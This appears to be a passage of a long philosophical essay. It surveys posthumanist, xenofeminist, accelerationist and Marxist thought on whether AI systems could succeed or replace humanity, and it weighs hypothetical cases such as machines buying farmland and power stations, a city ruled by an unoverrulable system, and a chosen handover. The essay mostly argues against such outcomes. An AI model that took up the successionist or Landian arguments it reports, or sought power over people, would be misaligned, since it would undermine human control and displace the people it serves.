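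This helps to explain why a company records a river in its accounts only as a cost, but the explanation is too broad. Roman and Buddhist writers spoke of humankind many centuries before most people worked for wages. Caurine could answer that the idea did not shape daily life so strongly then. Plantations are a harder case, because their owners made fortunes from the labour of people they classed with livestock. Owners of capital can evidently profit from people's work without recognising them as human.

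The practical proposal is the "ecological council". The workers' councils of the early twentieth century consisted of delegates whom their workmates could recall. Caurine would extend the idea to a process that plans production around the needs of other species and the limits of soils and rivers. A council for the River Severn, for example, would work out how much water the eels need before telling the factories how much they could take. One argument for this is that an economy depends on natural cycles that nobody can manage by regulating people alone. The other is that communists oppose domination and shouldn't decide in advance that only humans can suffer it.

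Caurine acknowledges that it isn't clear what counts as domination between species, and that most associations would probably go on favouring people. The essay also leaves future councils to work out how other species would be represented, which is a large gap. Eels, for example, can't recall a delegate, so some person has to speak for them and other people have to judge whether she has got it right.

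Caurine describes a communism that overcomes "the limits of the human species", but warns against reading this as welcoming human extinction. The essay separates the fate of the species from the fate of "species as a social category". People would still exist, but their livelihood would no longer depend on their species any more than on their race or class. The essay barely mentions machines, though a footnote lists tools and machinery among the things that capital counts as nonhuman, and it doesn't discuss AI. When Caurine writes that productive activity would no longer be exclusively human, the subject is living things and the natural cycles they depend on, so giving an AI system a seat on the council would need a separate argument.

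### Who is left to act?

Some Marxists think posthumanists deny the human agency still needed to deal with environmental problems. *Humanism Contra Post-humanism* (Sunyoung Ahn, 2023), published in *Historical Materialism*, argues that posthumanists accuse humanists of inventing a domineering human subject, then replace it with a being that is mainly passive, finite and vulnerable. Ahn argues that this leaves nobody to make history and deepens the alienation people already feel. She would rather see human beings as the means to a more viable world, for nonhumans as well as themselves. Matthew Flisfeder has similarly argued that a theory without a human subject at its centre has nothing to drive political change.

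The charge doesn't fit everyone. Haraway took her model of politics from the Livermore Action Group, which campaigned against a nuclear weapons laboratory and, as she describes it, held together witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists. Hayles now comes close to agreeing with Ahn. The summary of her latest book, *Bacteria to AI* (Hayles, 2025), says that humans are the only species able to act on a global scale to prevent collapse. She emphasizes the microbes in the human body, which she says outnumber our own cells ten to one, though biologists who recounted in 2016 found the numbers roughly equal. But she told Damiani that people also act as individuals. Anna Karenina's decision to throw herself under a train, for example, also kills her microbes, which is hardly in their interest.

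Ahn's charge better fits what Hayles wrote in 1999. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued in the 1970s that people must never hand over judgement to computers, however good the programs became. Hayles answered that conscious agency had never been "in control". Her best evidence was Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a navy ship. When the steering failed, the crew had to work out the ship's position with charts and pocket calculators. They settled into an efficient way of dividing the calculations before any of them realised they had done so. On this view, thinking has always taken place across groups of people and their instruments, and working with intelligent machines continues that practice.

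This is a good account of how the crew calculated, but it doesn't answer Weizenbaum. The sailors spread the calculation around the bridge without losing the ability to decide where the ship should go. Setting goals and reaching them, which is what Chin and colleagues mean by control, doesn't need one sovereign mind. A council in Leeds could rely on machines for nearly all its reasoning and still sometimes reject the budget. People's ability to change course is what matters, and someone can care about that without believing that conscious will controls everything.

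Stephen Tumino's criticism is harsher. In *Animal Matters and Sublime Pets* (Tumino, 2024) he mocks the philosopher Jacques Derrida for theorising about his shame when his cat saw him naked, and argues that posthumanists who discard species-being hide the conflict between workers and owners. He adds that talk of hybrid life suits the biotech industry. That may well be so, but an idea that suits an industry can still be true. Herbrechter partly concedes the link to business, and says theorists were a little naive to celebrate hybrid identities while businesses were turning them into new markets.

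A 2024 essay in the journal Rethinking Marxism replies to Ahn and Flisfeder from an Althusserian position. It agrees that posthumanism is apolitical, but attributes this to an ideological structure that posthumanism shares with humanism, so a return to Marxist humanism would bring back the same problem. It proposes a theoretical antihumanism that draws on Spinoza, who thought of people as parts of nature that become more powerful by combining. The river example shows why this might appeal. Nobody learns what to do from a call for "humanity" to save the eels. It would be more useful to know who owns the pumps, which union's members run them and what would happen to a manager who switched them off. Ahn could accept all of that and point out that the union's members still have to believe they can act. The two sides explain political action differently, but on both accounts people have to close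 the sluice.

### Sharing the world and yielding it

Critical posthumanists want humanity to give up its exclusive privileges and share them with other beings, while successionists want humanity to hand them over to machines. Accepting the first does not commit anyone to the second, because a humanity that no longer exists or has no say isn't sharing anything. Hayles writes that the posthuman "does not really mean the end of humanity", only the end of a conception of the human that fitted a rich and powerful few. She closes her book by hoping that humans will survive long-term alongside other life forms, "biological and artificial".

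Sharing may still be demanding for people. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *Bacteria to AI*, N. Katherine Hayles would let AI systems explore what interests them and refuse what doesn't. The relationship, which she calls "technosymbiosis", may also go badly. She reminded the podcast The Good Robot that biologists count parasites as symbionts too.

None of these writers discusses the four test cases, so we have to infer their verdicts from their premises. They would all condemn *imposed replacement*, in which the last town empties because a data centre has used up its river. They would probably also notice that the fish would have died before the people left, which the humanists missed.

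Haraway would see no harm in the implants that begin the transformation, but she would ask who paid for them and who assembled the chips. Hayles would worry more about the outcome, because her nightmare is a culture of posthumans who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories". Descendants who run on hardware and never feel hunger may fit that description. But she also says that "human" and "posthuman" overlap at every stage, so she couldn't say which generation had gone too far.

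They disagree about *rule by machines*. Someone who took what Hayles wrote in 1999 literally might see Leeds as one more system in which people and instruments think together, but Herbrechter would not. He says that each time people accept that AI has become as good as they are at something, they are "giving up a piece" of themselves and becoming more dependent. He wants AI that assists people and cannot replace them. This is too strict as a general rule, since using a calculator doesn't diminish anyone, but it fairly describes a city where nobody remembers how to overrule the system.

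The *chosen handover* looks like the hardest case for people who have renounced human privilege. If humans have no special claim to the Earth, they seem to have no grounds for refusing to leave it to wiser and kinder machines. A posthumanist could still reject the handover on the grounds alone that humanity is treating the planet as its own property by giving it away. Only humans took part in the thirty-year debate, and nobody spoke for the other species that would have to live under whatever the machines decided. This objection would be much weaker if the machines promised to look after other species better than people ever have, and kept the promise.

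## Xenofeminism and the claim that reason need not stay human

Critical posthumanists mostly think that humanists prized reason too highly. A smaller group of writers on the left think that reason was the best part of humanism and that people should follow it even if it changes them beyond recognition. Some are feminists who want to free people from roles treated as natural. Others are philosophers who argue that a machine able to give and judge reasons would deserve the name "human" as much as anyone. That idea is more useful to a successionist than anything in Haraway or Braidotti, because it suggests that machines could inherit what people value most in themselves.

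### The Xenofeminist Manifesto

Annie Goh (2019), in *Appropriating the Alien*, traces xenofeminism to a 2014 conference in Berlin, where its six authors met. They called themselves Laboria Cuboniks, an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians. In *Xenofeminism* (2015), they urged feminists to take over reason and technology instead of leaving them to men. They drew heavily on Shulamith Firestone, who proposed in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that women use technology to escape the inequality that comes with bearing children.

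The collective's most provocative claim is that building freedom "involves not less but more alienation". The alienation they welcome is distance from whatever seems natural or goes without saying. A woman whose family expects her to nurse her father because she is his daughter needs some of this distance before she can ask why her brother isn't doing it. To a Marxist, the claim sounds like a call for harsher work for people like the Leicester seamstress, but the collective also attacks the drudgery of work and the miserable pay of women in the electronics industry.

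Marx admired much the same ability to step back from what one is doing, and he thought factory work alienates people from it. Xenofeminists therefore use "alienation" for something close to what Marx thought alienated workers had lost. In *Xenofeminism: A Framework to Hack the Human*, Peter Heft (2021) reports that Lucca Fraser, a member of the collective, has since called the term "needlessly confusing". Heft defends it against Jules Joanne Gleeson, who sees alienation as a feature of class domination, by answering that xenofeminists want to abolish that kind of alienation too. Their disagreement is largely about what the word means. Still, stepping back doesn't free anybody by itself. The daughter may see that custom gave her the job and still have no one else to do it.

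This is partly why the collective cares so much about tools. It calls itself gender-abolitionist because it wants the traits that people now sort into masculine and feminine to stop determining who has power over whom. It doesn't want everyone to be alike ("Let a hundred sexes bloom!"). Hormones are its best example. The internet let people learn how hormones work and buy them without a clinic's approval. Laboria Cuboniks welcomes this, but doesn't see replacing the rule of bureaucrats with the rule of the market as a victory. It would like medicine to work like open-source software, which anyone may use, inspect and improve.

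Xenofeminists also want a politics built from "the needs of every human". They know that earlier universalists often treated men as if they had no sex and white people as if they had no race. Like Fanon, they conclude that the remedy is a better universal, which they want people to build from the bottom up.

The manifesto ends with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Nature can't literally be unjust, but it can be unjust to leave people with a harm that others know how to prevent, as when a woman bleeds to death in childbirth because the nearest clinic has no blood. Her death is the reason to act, and the fact that it is natural gives no reason either way. The collective accepts this when it rejects nature as a basis for "any political justification whatsoever". The same rule counts against anyone who defends AI successors as the next stage of evolution, since evolution doesn't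 give humanity a duty to make room for machines any more than nature gives women a duty to have children.

The xenofeminist manifesto says that "nothing is so sacred" that people can't re-engineer it, including "gender and the human". But the aim is to widen "our aperture of freedom", which requires somebody to enjoy that freedom. The manifesto doesn't discuss AI successors. Its wording would allow descendants whom we would find very strange, but it doesn't support replacing the people whose needs it starts from.

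Laboria Cuboniks write that slowing down and scaling back is a possibility "available only to the few" and would end in catastrophe for the many. They were arguing with people who hope to escape capitalism in small communities. Someone could now quote the line against a pause in building more powerful AI, but the cases differ. A poor country that gave up tractors and antibiotics would lose a great many lives, while a pause in training the largest models would delay new benefits, perhaps including cures, without taking away any that people already have.

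### Negarestani: from reasons to the inhuman

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani gives the fullest account of what it might mean to follow reason past the human. By "inhuman" he means the power within people to revise what they take themselves to be, not cruelty. The main argument of his dense two-part essay *The Labor of the Inhuman*, with some later additions, runs as follows.

1. People differ from other animals because they can give reasons and ask for them. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke. A person who shouts "fire" can say why she thinks so, and can take it back when somebody shows her the burnt toast. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, calls this ability sapience, and contrasts it with sentience, the capacity to feel and react.
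2. Anyone who makes a claim takes on its consequences. Negarestani gets this from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. If the woman says the building is on fire and then sits down to finish her crossword, she either doesn't mean it or hasn't understood it.
3. To be human is to take on a commitment of this kind. "Human" is then a standing that people have to live up to, and nobody can know in advance everything it will require.
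4. Only reasons can correct reasons. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, calls this the autonomy of reason. Habit and biology may explain why people think as they do, but they can't settle whether people are right.
5. People who commit themselves to being human therefore also commit themselves to revising their idea of a human being. Negarestani borrows Foucault's face in the sand and casts reason as the wave. After enough revisions, he says, one should ask whether it is still useful to call what remains human.
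6. Reasoning is something one does, and it consists of simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. Anything that combined those abilities in the right way would reason, whether or not it was alive.
7. "Human" is therefore a title that people can pass on. In a summary of the argument, Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, offers it to any animal or machine that can take responsibility for its judgements. Whoever grants the title must also accept the newcomer's freedom: "Liberate that which liberates itself from you".

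He goes further in the second part of *What Is Philosophy?*, an essay in the art journal e-flux, where he proposes a new test of general intelligence based on whether a mind can conceive of something better than itself and strive to bring it about. He argues that a species able to recognise the good "must not obstruct but rather expedite" the arrival of such an intelligence, which would acknowledge its makers as part of its history but would not let them hold it back. This is as close as he comes to successionism, because he tells people to help bring about a greater intelligence but doesn't tell them to die out afterwards.

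The claim that reasoning doesn't need a living body is easier to believe now than it was in 2014. The problem is that Negarestani changes the meaning of "human" from membership in a species to a status. A woman in a coma can't give reasons for anything, but she is still a human being. If "human" means someone who can answer for what they say and do, then the argument shows that such beings must keep revising their idea of what they are, but not that our species should give up its bodies or its need for company.

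Being open to revising a commitment also doesn't give anyone a reason to revise it. A good chemist will give up any theory if the evidence goes against it, but this willingness isn't evidence against the periodic table. People could examine their attachment to their children, or to having bodies at all, and find excellent reasons to keep it. Negarestani rarely considers this possibility, and his image of the wave makes it easy to forget.

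His conclusion about freedom is right to the extent that people should not own a machine that can answer for itself. But parents who owe a grown daughter her freedom don't owe her the house they live in, and she has duties to them too. A machine with the same standing could demand that people not enslave it, and they could demand that it not drive them out. Negarestani wrote that he had developed objections to his summary but left them for another occasion.

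Negarestani treats his opponents less carefully. He says that humanists who believe in a fixed human essence and antihumanists who want to destroy it make the same mistake of deriving what people ought to do from a finished account of what they are. That doesn't fit Althusser, whose antihumanism was a thesis about how to explain history. Negarestani also mocks "kitsch Marxism", whose adherents respond to every proposal by asking who decides and never produce any standards of their own. This describes some academic seminars fairly, but people still need to ask who decides when, for example, a few companies are buying up farmland.

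### Brassier's defence of Prometheus

Critics have long called such ambitions Promethean, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. The philosopher Ray Brassier accepts the name and defended it in a 2013 talk in New York, which the website Dreamflesh discusses, and then in an essay. Brassier, whom Heft quotes, doesn't believe in any "predetermined limit to what we can achieve", and he thinks people may remake themselves as freely as they remake their surroundings.

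His main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thinks that human life mixes things people make with things they are given. Dupuy accepts that people can shape much of what shapes them, and asks only that they respect the "fragile equilibrium" between the made and the given. A Promethean answers that what looks given is often something people could have made differently. Nobody regrets that vaccination eradicated smallpox, for example, though the disease had been a given for thousands of years.

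So Dupuy has to say which givens matter, just as Noonan had to say which needs matter. One plausible candidate is the fact that parents don't design their children. A daughter whose parents had picked her height, temperament and talent for the cello might feel that they had ordered her from a catalogue. That is a reasonable worry, but it concerns the daughter and doesn't depend on a general balance between the given and the made.

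However, Brassier's own argument, like Steinhoff's, permits people to transform themselves without recommending that they do so, let alone that machines replace them. In the same way, a surgeon who sees no fixed limit to what surgery can do still needs a reason to operate on a particular patient.

### Nick Land and the two accelerationisms

Accelerationists think, roughly, that the future lies in pushing capitalism's technology further instead of retreating from it. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto in 2013 proposing to use that technology for common ends, and xenofeminism emerged partly in response. On the right, Nick Land, who worked at Warwick University in the 1990s, sees no need for it to serve anyone's ends. O'Sullivan notes in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* that Land inspired both Negarestani and Brassier, so they disagree from a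 partly shared intellectual background.

Land argues that intelligence frees itself through capital. A firm that calculates better than its rivals makes more money and buys better machines, which calculate better still. Better calculation starts as a means to human ends and becomes the goal of the process. On this view, machines that outgrow their owners would be a success, and people who object would only be in the way.

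Negarestani attacks this view in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an essay written as a talk and published on the website Triple Ampersand. He is a hostile source and calls the essay polemical, but several of his arguments are good. Land holds that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that doesn't. Negarestani replies that this might predict the winner, but it can't show that the winner ought to win. He makes a similar point about prices, which he calls signals and not reasons. A cheap shirt may come from a clever machine or from a seamstress who can't afford to refuse overtime, and a buyer can't tell which from the price.

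Land also argues that if everything people want leads through an artificial oracle he calls Pythia, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but he doesn't write for the sake of oxygen. One could also object that if whatever survives deserves to survive, by Land's standard, then a humanity that shut the machines down and carried on would deserve to survive too.

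Vincent Le, whom Negarestani discusses, has a better argument in Land's defense. He calls the rationalists dogmatic humanists because they insist that all real thinking must resemble people arguing with one another. A superior intelligence might have no use for this habit. Negarestani can reply that Le has to give reasons for this claim. That is true, but it only shows that people can't argue without reasons, and a machine might manage without arguing. Such a machine couldn't give us any reason to think that it should defeat us, though it might well do so.

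Fraser used artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can, to show how left and right accelerationists differ. According to the abstract of her talk on the website Glass Bead, both regard it as an "emancipation of intelligence", Land's phrase. Those on the right hope it will bring private exit, an escape from society for people in a position to leave, while those on the left hope it will bring *Geist*, Hegel's word for mind or spirit, which here means a society thinking rationally together. Fraser connects the emancipation of intelligence with the Enlightenment's refusal to treat nature as sacred, and with a long campaign to abolish gender.

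This division is useful because the same machine could serve either purpose, and its owners will have much influence over which. But neither wing explains how intelligence itself, rather than an intelligent being, could be unfree. Freeing an AI system from the company that owns it might be emancipation if the system can suffer or make choices, but making a system bigger doesn't free anyone if all it does is calculate very well.

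Alexander Galloway, in *Brometheanism*, accuses the left accelerationists of paternalism and says they offer "precisely what dot-com entrepreneurs want to see from the left". Negarestani invites this criticism when he makes a hero of the engineer, who refuses to treat any foundation as fixed. He does want communities to assess what engineers propose, but engineers can change the world much faster than anyone can organise an assessment, and he doesn't explain how the assessors would keep up.

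### Whose alienation?

Goh attended the launch of the manifesto in Berlin. When an audience member asked about the link between "xeno" and xenophobia, the members replied that some of them were queer, trans or mothers, and that all of them were white and from the Global North. Goh thinks this shows in the text. The sentence "We are all alienated" covers both a Berlin artist who feels out of place at parties and a migrant whom US law calls an alien, though only the migrant risks deportation. Goh argues that a new universalism will repeat the old one's mistakes unless it reckons with colonialism and slavery, and she suggests that Wynter would be a better guide.

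She also objects to the manifesto's closeness to Land, who was fond of the prefix "xeno" and ran a blog at an address containing it. She complains, too, that accelerationists overlook the people who do the work and how differently machines affect them.

Heft answers that the "we" refers to everyone whom patriarchy excludes, that it does not imply they all have the same experience, and that people can opt in to it. He also says that capitalism now reaches everybody, so a universal claim describes the world as it is. He concedes that trying to speak for everyone has the problems Goh describes, but thinks Hester's later work and theorists of race could help to solve them.

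The charge about Land is the weakest, because using a prefix doesn't commit anyone to the opinions of other people who like it. The charge about labour is fair against Land but less fair against the manifesto, which discusses factory workers and the Ghanaian villages that receive the rich world's electronic waste. Heft's reply about opting in is the least satisfactory part of his defence, because the villagers can't refuse the waste the way a reader can refuse to call herself a xenofeminist. Nobody could opt out of a world that machines had taken over either, so a movement that wants to transform the human must let people refuse as well as join.

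Heft takes the idea further than the collective does. He argues that people have no stable self, only a series of masks, so "Humanism becomes an empty set". He also welcomes the possibility of posthumans. His view of the self may loosen people's attachment to their present form, but it makes it harder to say who would gain from changing it.

### Hester's correction

The most useful criticism comes from Helen Hester, a member of the collective. In *Sapience + Care*, she admits that xenofeminism "still sits on the side of the human" and that the manifesto neither named nor examined this loyalty. She doesn't want to abandon it. She takes the idea of sapience from Negarestani and treats it as something one does, so apes and AI systems might do it too. But she thinks that reason alone could produce a selfish group of reasoners who respect only those able to respect them in return.

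Her example is the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, who shares much of this rationalism. He argues that people deserve special treatment because they make themselves into works of art and animals don't. "Life is cheap," he writes. "Pies are art." Hester reads this passage as a defence of slaughtering animals. A machine could conceivably make a similar argument about humans.

Hester therefore adds care, which extends to people who can't reciprocate, such as someone with a severe brain injury. She is wary of the word because care can use up the lives of those who provide it, mostly women. In other work she has argued against making it the basis of a better society. She wants people to argue about who should provide care and how, instead of assuming that it comes naturally to anyone.

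Hester also claims that reason and care were never separate, because the ability to respond brings an obligation to respond. (Haraway's pun "response-ability" covers both.) This isn't quite right. If a child is drowning, a strong swimmer has a duty that a non-swimmer lacks, but the duty comes from the child's danger together with the swimmer's strength. A swimmer who didn't care could see all this and walk on. Something could evidently have reason or care without the other, so the plus sign in Hester's title is more accurate than her claim.

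She wants to keep the category "human" for now, because it still helps people to act together, while preparing for its "elimination via transformation", by which she means that people would change until the category no longer described them. She hopes that they would become better at looking after one another and the planet as they changed, and she ends by hoping that xenofeminists can be "posthumanists for humanity".

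### An heir or a stranger

Suppose a machine in Rotterdam reasons superbly and has no human needs. It is never hungry, ill or lonely, and it wouldn't mind being switched off. It argues honestly, keeps its promises and admits its mistakes. It once persuaded the city's engineers not to build a flood barrier that would have failed. If everyone in Rotterdam died, would this machine be their heir?

On Negarestani's account, the machine would have a strong claim to succeed humanity, since it meets his conditions for being called "human". It also learned to argue from people and would carry on what they began. Students inherit from their teachers in this way without being related to them, and a mathematician might reasonably be glad that somebody would finish her proof.

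But the machine also needs something to reason about, and people get much of that from their needs. Negarestani says that an advanced intelligence would pursue ends that it never finishes achieving, as people do when they act to be healthy or free. He says that a mind that understood its own interest would ultimately aim to preserve and develop the autonomy of intelligence, and would be neither benevolent nor malevolent. The Rotterdam machine could then follow every argument about the widower's hip and still have no reason of its own to mend the lift in his building.

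This problem can be avoided if pain gives a reason to act to anyone who understands it, whether or not they can feel it themselves. Many moral philosophers think it does. If they are right, a machine that reasoned well enough would be motivated to mend the lift. Others think that reasons to act depend on what one already cares about, in which case the machine could reason flawlessly and still leave the lift broken. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and it would be rash to risk the human species on either view being right.

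Negarestani's own view of reason implies a further role for people. He thinks that reasoning is social, because a thinker needs others who can catch her mistakes. Other machines could check the Rotterdam machine's algebra. But if none of them had ever been in pain, only people or animals could show them when they had got pain wrong. Once people and animals were gone, the machines might stay mistaken about pain for ever, even if their beliefs about it were perfectly consistent.

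The machine would thus inherit people's methods of argument, though much of what they argued about would be foreign to it. Because it could reason, it would deserve a hearing and should not be owned, despite that difference. Inheriting these methods would not entitle it to the world while people were still using it, since nobody is obliged to die because an heir is ready.

### What they would accept

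None of these writers considers the four test cases, so the verdicts are inferences. Negarestani comes closest to giving one, on *rule by machines*. In 2025 he wrote that a system people can only admire, fear or obey is a sovereign, not a partner in reason, and that whatever claims authority over us must stay open to challenge and correction. The system in Leeds fails this test because the residents have forgotten how to overrule it. It might pass if other machines examined and corrected its decisions, since he doesn't say that the correctors must be human. Xenofeminists would find that harder to accept, because they want "collective self-mastery", which residents don't have if they only watch one machine correct another.

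All of them except Land would condemn *imposed replacement*. Laboria Cuboniks object to technology that serves only capital and so benefits only a few. Negarestani would say that the machines' victory proves nothing about whether they should have won. If Negarestani's account of Land is fair, Land has no standard by which to judge that the three companies did wrong.

*Transformation* is the future most of them hope for. Xenofeminists would ask whether the woman's neighbours could get the gene therapy too, and whether anyone held a patent on it. Brassier would see no point at which her descendants had to stop changing. Hester's phrase "elimination via transformation" describes the story almost exactly, but she would be disappointed if the descendants who lived on hardware reasoned brilliantly but no longer looked after anybody.

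Negarestani's earlier and later work lead to different views of the *chosen handover*. Thirty years of debate is about as close as a whole society could come to giving and asking for reasons, and his earlier instruction not to obstruct a greater intelligence seems to favour the result. By his definition, humanity wouldn't even end, because the machines would count as human. But that wouldn't comfort a person who regrets having no grandchildren. By 2025 Negarestani was putting more weight on arrangements that people can challenge and repair, and the handover isn't one of them. Hester would probably ask about the last people alive, who would grow old with no one younger to look after them. The machines in the story are kind and might look after them very well, but if they didn't, it would be too late to change the decision.

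## Capital as the thing that replaces people

Successionists usually imagine that humanity will be succeeded by a mind, whether one that reasons well, like the machine in Rotterdam, or one that just out-calculates everyone. Many Marxists suspect that the successor would be capital. Firms already buy land, hire, fire and expand without anybody deciding that expansion is good for people. If machines took over every job, including the owners', this process could continue without people. Humanity would have lost the Earth to an arrangement it had made itself, and the machines' intelligence would have made little difference.

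### Value as an "automatic subject"

The seamstress in Leicester sells her working day to buy food, and once she has eaten, she has what she wanted from the exchange. The factory's owner starts with money and aims to end with more of it. Suppose he spends £200 on cloth, power and a day of her labour, and sells the collars for £260. No sum is enough in the way that a dinner is enough for her, so he puts the £260 back into production. If he doesn't, a rival who does will soon undercut him.

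Marx calls value the "automatic subject" of this circuit. Money turns into cloth and labour, then into collars, then back into money. Value lasts through these changes, and everybody's activity ends up serving its growth, whatever they want. Degen (2026), in *Mind Control Without Controller*, points out that this holds even for an owner who sincerely believes the world needs his product. Degen also warns against treating value as a non-human agent alongside the human ones. Value arises from one particular way of dividing work, through buying and selling, so it is "ultimately a product of human agency".

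People find this hard to see because relations between people take the form of things, an idea of Marx's that the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács called reification. A shirt's £40 price seems to be a property of the shirt, like its weight. On Marx's account, the price mainly reflects how much work shirts take across the whole trade, so it is a relation between the seamstress and thousands of people she will never meet. The machine that sets her pace is likewise the past work of engineers and steelworkers, though to her it is just a thing. Marx writes in an 1863 manuscript that past labour "becomes the sovereign of living, present labor" (quoted in The Charnel-House, *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, 2016).

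Degen finds a similar illusion in talk of AI as an independent creature. People admire a translation program and forget the millions of translators whose work its makers collected without paying. The use of unpaid work is a good reason to pay the translators, but a weaker reason to doubt that the program can act on its own, since children also learn from other people's unpaid effort. A machine built entirely from human labour could still leave the people who did that labour with nothing to do.

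A thought experiment by the media theorist Atle Mikkola Kjøsen suggests that value might outlast people, although it should disappear with them if it exists only because they act in certain ways.

### Kjøsen's economy without people

Marx assumes that only human labour creates new value. Suppose a seamstress sews collars for eight hours a day, and each hour of average labour adds £20. The cloth, the power and the wear on the sewing machine come to £100 a day, which reappears in the price of the collars. Her labour adds £160, so the day's collars are worth £260. Her daily wage is £100, because it takes other people five hours to produce the food, housing and other things she needs each day. The remaining £60 of the value she adds is surplus value, the product of three hours for which the owner pays nothing.

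Now he replaces her with a robot that does the same work and costs £100 a day in wear and electricity. While his rivals still employ people, collars sell at the old price and he keeps his £60. Once all of them have robots, competition pushes the price towards £200 and the surplus disappears. In Marx's terms the robot is dead labour, the stored-up work of whoever built it, and it can pass on its own cost but can't add to it. (This assumes that anyone can buy the robots. A firm that held the patents could go on charging £260.)

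If every trade did the same, there would be no surplus value anywhere. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx After Marxism*, expects automation to undermine capitalism in this way while leaving more and more people without work in "a planet of slums". Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* likewise concludes that a world where robots did all the work wouldn't be capitalist. It cites Kjøsen's *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?* for the premise that even sophisticated robots are dead labour.

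But Kjøsen also asks what would have to change for a machine to stop being dead labour, a question he takes up in *Inhuman Power* (Pluto Press, 2019), written with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff. According to Non.copyriot's summary, *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, the book challenges Marx's assumption that labour is exclusively human. When the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, it played moves that people would have called creative if a person had made them. That still isn't labour, because AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas a seamstress can learn to drive a van, as could an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

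Even an AGI wouldn't create value just by working, since Marx thinks work creates value only within certain social relations. Marx called wage workers free in a double sense. The seamstress may sell her working day to anyone she likes, and she is also "free" of any factory or farm that would let her live without selling it. Suppose an android is in the same position. The law treats it as a person, it owns nothing, and it needs £100 a day for electricity, computing time and repairs. It takes a job at that wage and adds £160 of value in eight hours, which leaves £60 for the firm. The sums are the same as the seamstress's because, on this view, creating value depends on the worker's position in the economy, not on the worker's body.

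The firm could then grow without any human customers. Ten androids leave it with £600 at the end of the day. Each further job costs £200 in materials and wages, so the firm can employ three more androids tomorrow, provided that three are looking for work. The androids spend their wages on power and parts that other androids make, and the firms spend their profits on one another's products. Demand would shift from collars to things androids need, such as bearings. Human owners wouldn't be necessary either. Marx treats the capitalist as someone who carries out a function, and the book suggests that software could carry it out too, as trading programs already do on the stock market.

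This weakens the hope that wiser and kinder minds will succeed humanity. An android manager that gave its workers a day off would face the same competitive pressure as a kind factory owner. The managers that expanded fastest would take over the rest, even if they would have preferred to do something else.

The weak point of the experiment is the androids' freedom. An owner who bought an android outright and kept it in a cupboard overnight would pay the same £100 for its upkeep and get the same collars. It seems odd that a hired android should create surplus value when an identical owned one doesn't. A Marxist can answer that value depends on how a society organises work, not on what the work produces. But then the owner has no reason to free his androids, and a class of machine wage workers may never form, even though people could still lose their jobs to machines.

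Not every machine takeover would be a victory for capital, either. A company can build an AI system for profit without making profit the system's goal. A system that seized the power stations by force and left nobody to trade with would end capitalism. The three companies' machines *bought* the farmland, ports and power stations, so they fit the Marxist account much better. That account is good at explaining why firms race to build such machines, but it is not much use for predicting what a very powerful one would do.

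### *Inhuman Power* and a surplus humanity

According to Pluto Press's summary of the book, AI on its present course will make humanity obsolete or turn people into transhumans "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe", and only communist revolution can prevent this.

Khreiche (2020) explains in *Book Review* that the book criticises two habits on the left. Some writers play down automation by pointing to the badly paid people who label data and check results behind the scenes. Others, including Mason in *Postcapitalism*, expect socialists to take over the machines that capitalism has built and put them to better use. The book replies that companies employ the data labellers partly to automate their jobs as well, and have designed the machines to serve capital. If AGI came, humanity might be "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital".

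In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford told Justie that he didn't expect work to end suddenly. He compared the change to a slow tsunami, in which each financial crisis removes some jobs and leaves others for people who watch over machines. He thought the problem would be "perhaps not so much joblessness as powerlessness". Early capitalists drove people off the land and into factories because they needed workers. Dyer-Witheford imagined this history running in reverse, with capital gradually pushing workers aside and then discarding them. Nick Land also describes capital breaking free of people, but he celebrates it.

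This begins to fill a gap in Althusser's theory, which couldn't explain where struggle would come from once production no longer needed people. Dyer-Witheford's answer is that people should refuse now, through strikes by gig workers, protests by employees of technology companies and campaigns against surveillance. These would win people the time to govern AI together. A strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, so his argument implies a deadline. When he gave the interview, he thought AI was still rudimentary and very far from human-level intelligence, but the deadline looks closer now.

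The book closes with a proposal for a communist AI. People would expropriate the AI companies, own the systems collectively and use them for general benefit. They would work far fewer hours, though work wouldn't disappear. The aim is to end the compulsion to cut costs and sell faster, which faster automation alone would not do. How much of the existing technology could survive this change is an open question. The book describes a dispute over the network of container ships and warehouses that connects cheap labour with distant customers. The writer Jasper Bernes doubts that workers could take over a network built to exploit them, while the philosopher Alberto Toscano thinks it romantic to expect small communes to manage without one.

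The proposal specifies who should own AI but not how people would keep control of it. The choice between revolution and obsolescence also looks too stark. British workers won legal limits on their hours in the nineteenth century without a revolution. Ross (2021), in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, adds that owners who could no longer lengthen the working day turned to machinery and profited greatly from it. The workers still kept their shorter hours. The forecast is also open to doubt. *The Alien Capital* likewise presents capitalism as a technology that is outgrowing people. KINO!'s review of it, *All That Is Human Will Evaporate*, finds some of the argument premature but accepts that some of the tendencies are real.

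### Wright: working harder and smarter

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright denies that machines create value, at least so far. He starts with a thought experiment that seems to prove him wrong. A taxi driver sits in a box where the passengers can't see him, and is then replaced by a robot that drives the same way and costs the same to run. The company's profits don't change, so the robot appears to produce a surplus just as the driver did.

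Marxists often reply that value is a social relation between people. Wright calls this dogmatic because it only repeats the theory that the test puts in question. *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also in Cosmonaut, objects that Wright is echoing bourgeois economists, who say that Marx merely *defines* labour as the source of value. They do say that, but their agreement with Wright doesn't make him wrong.

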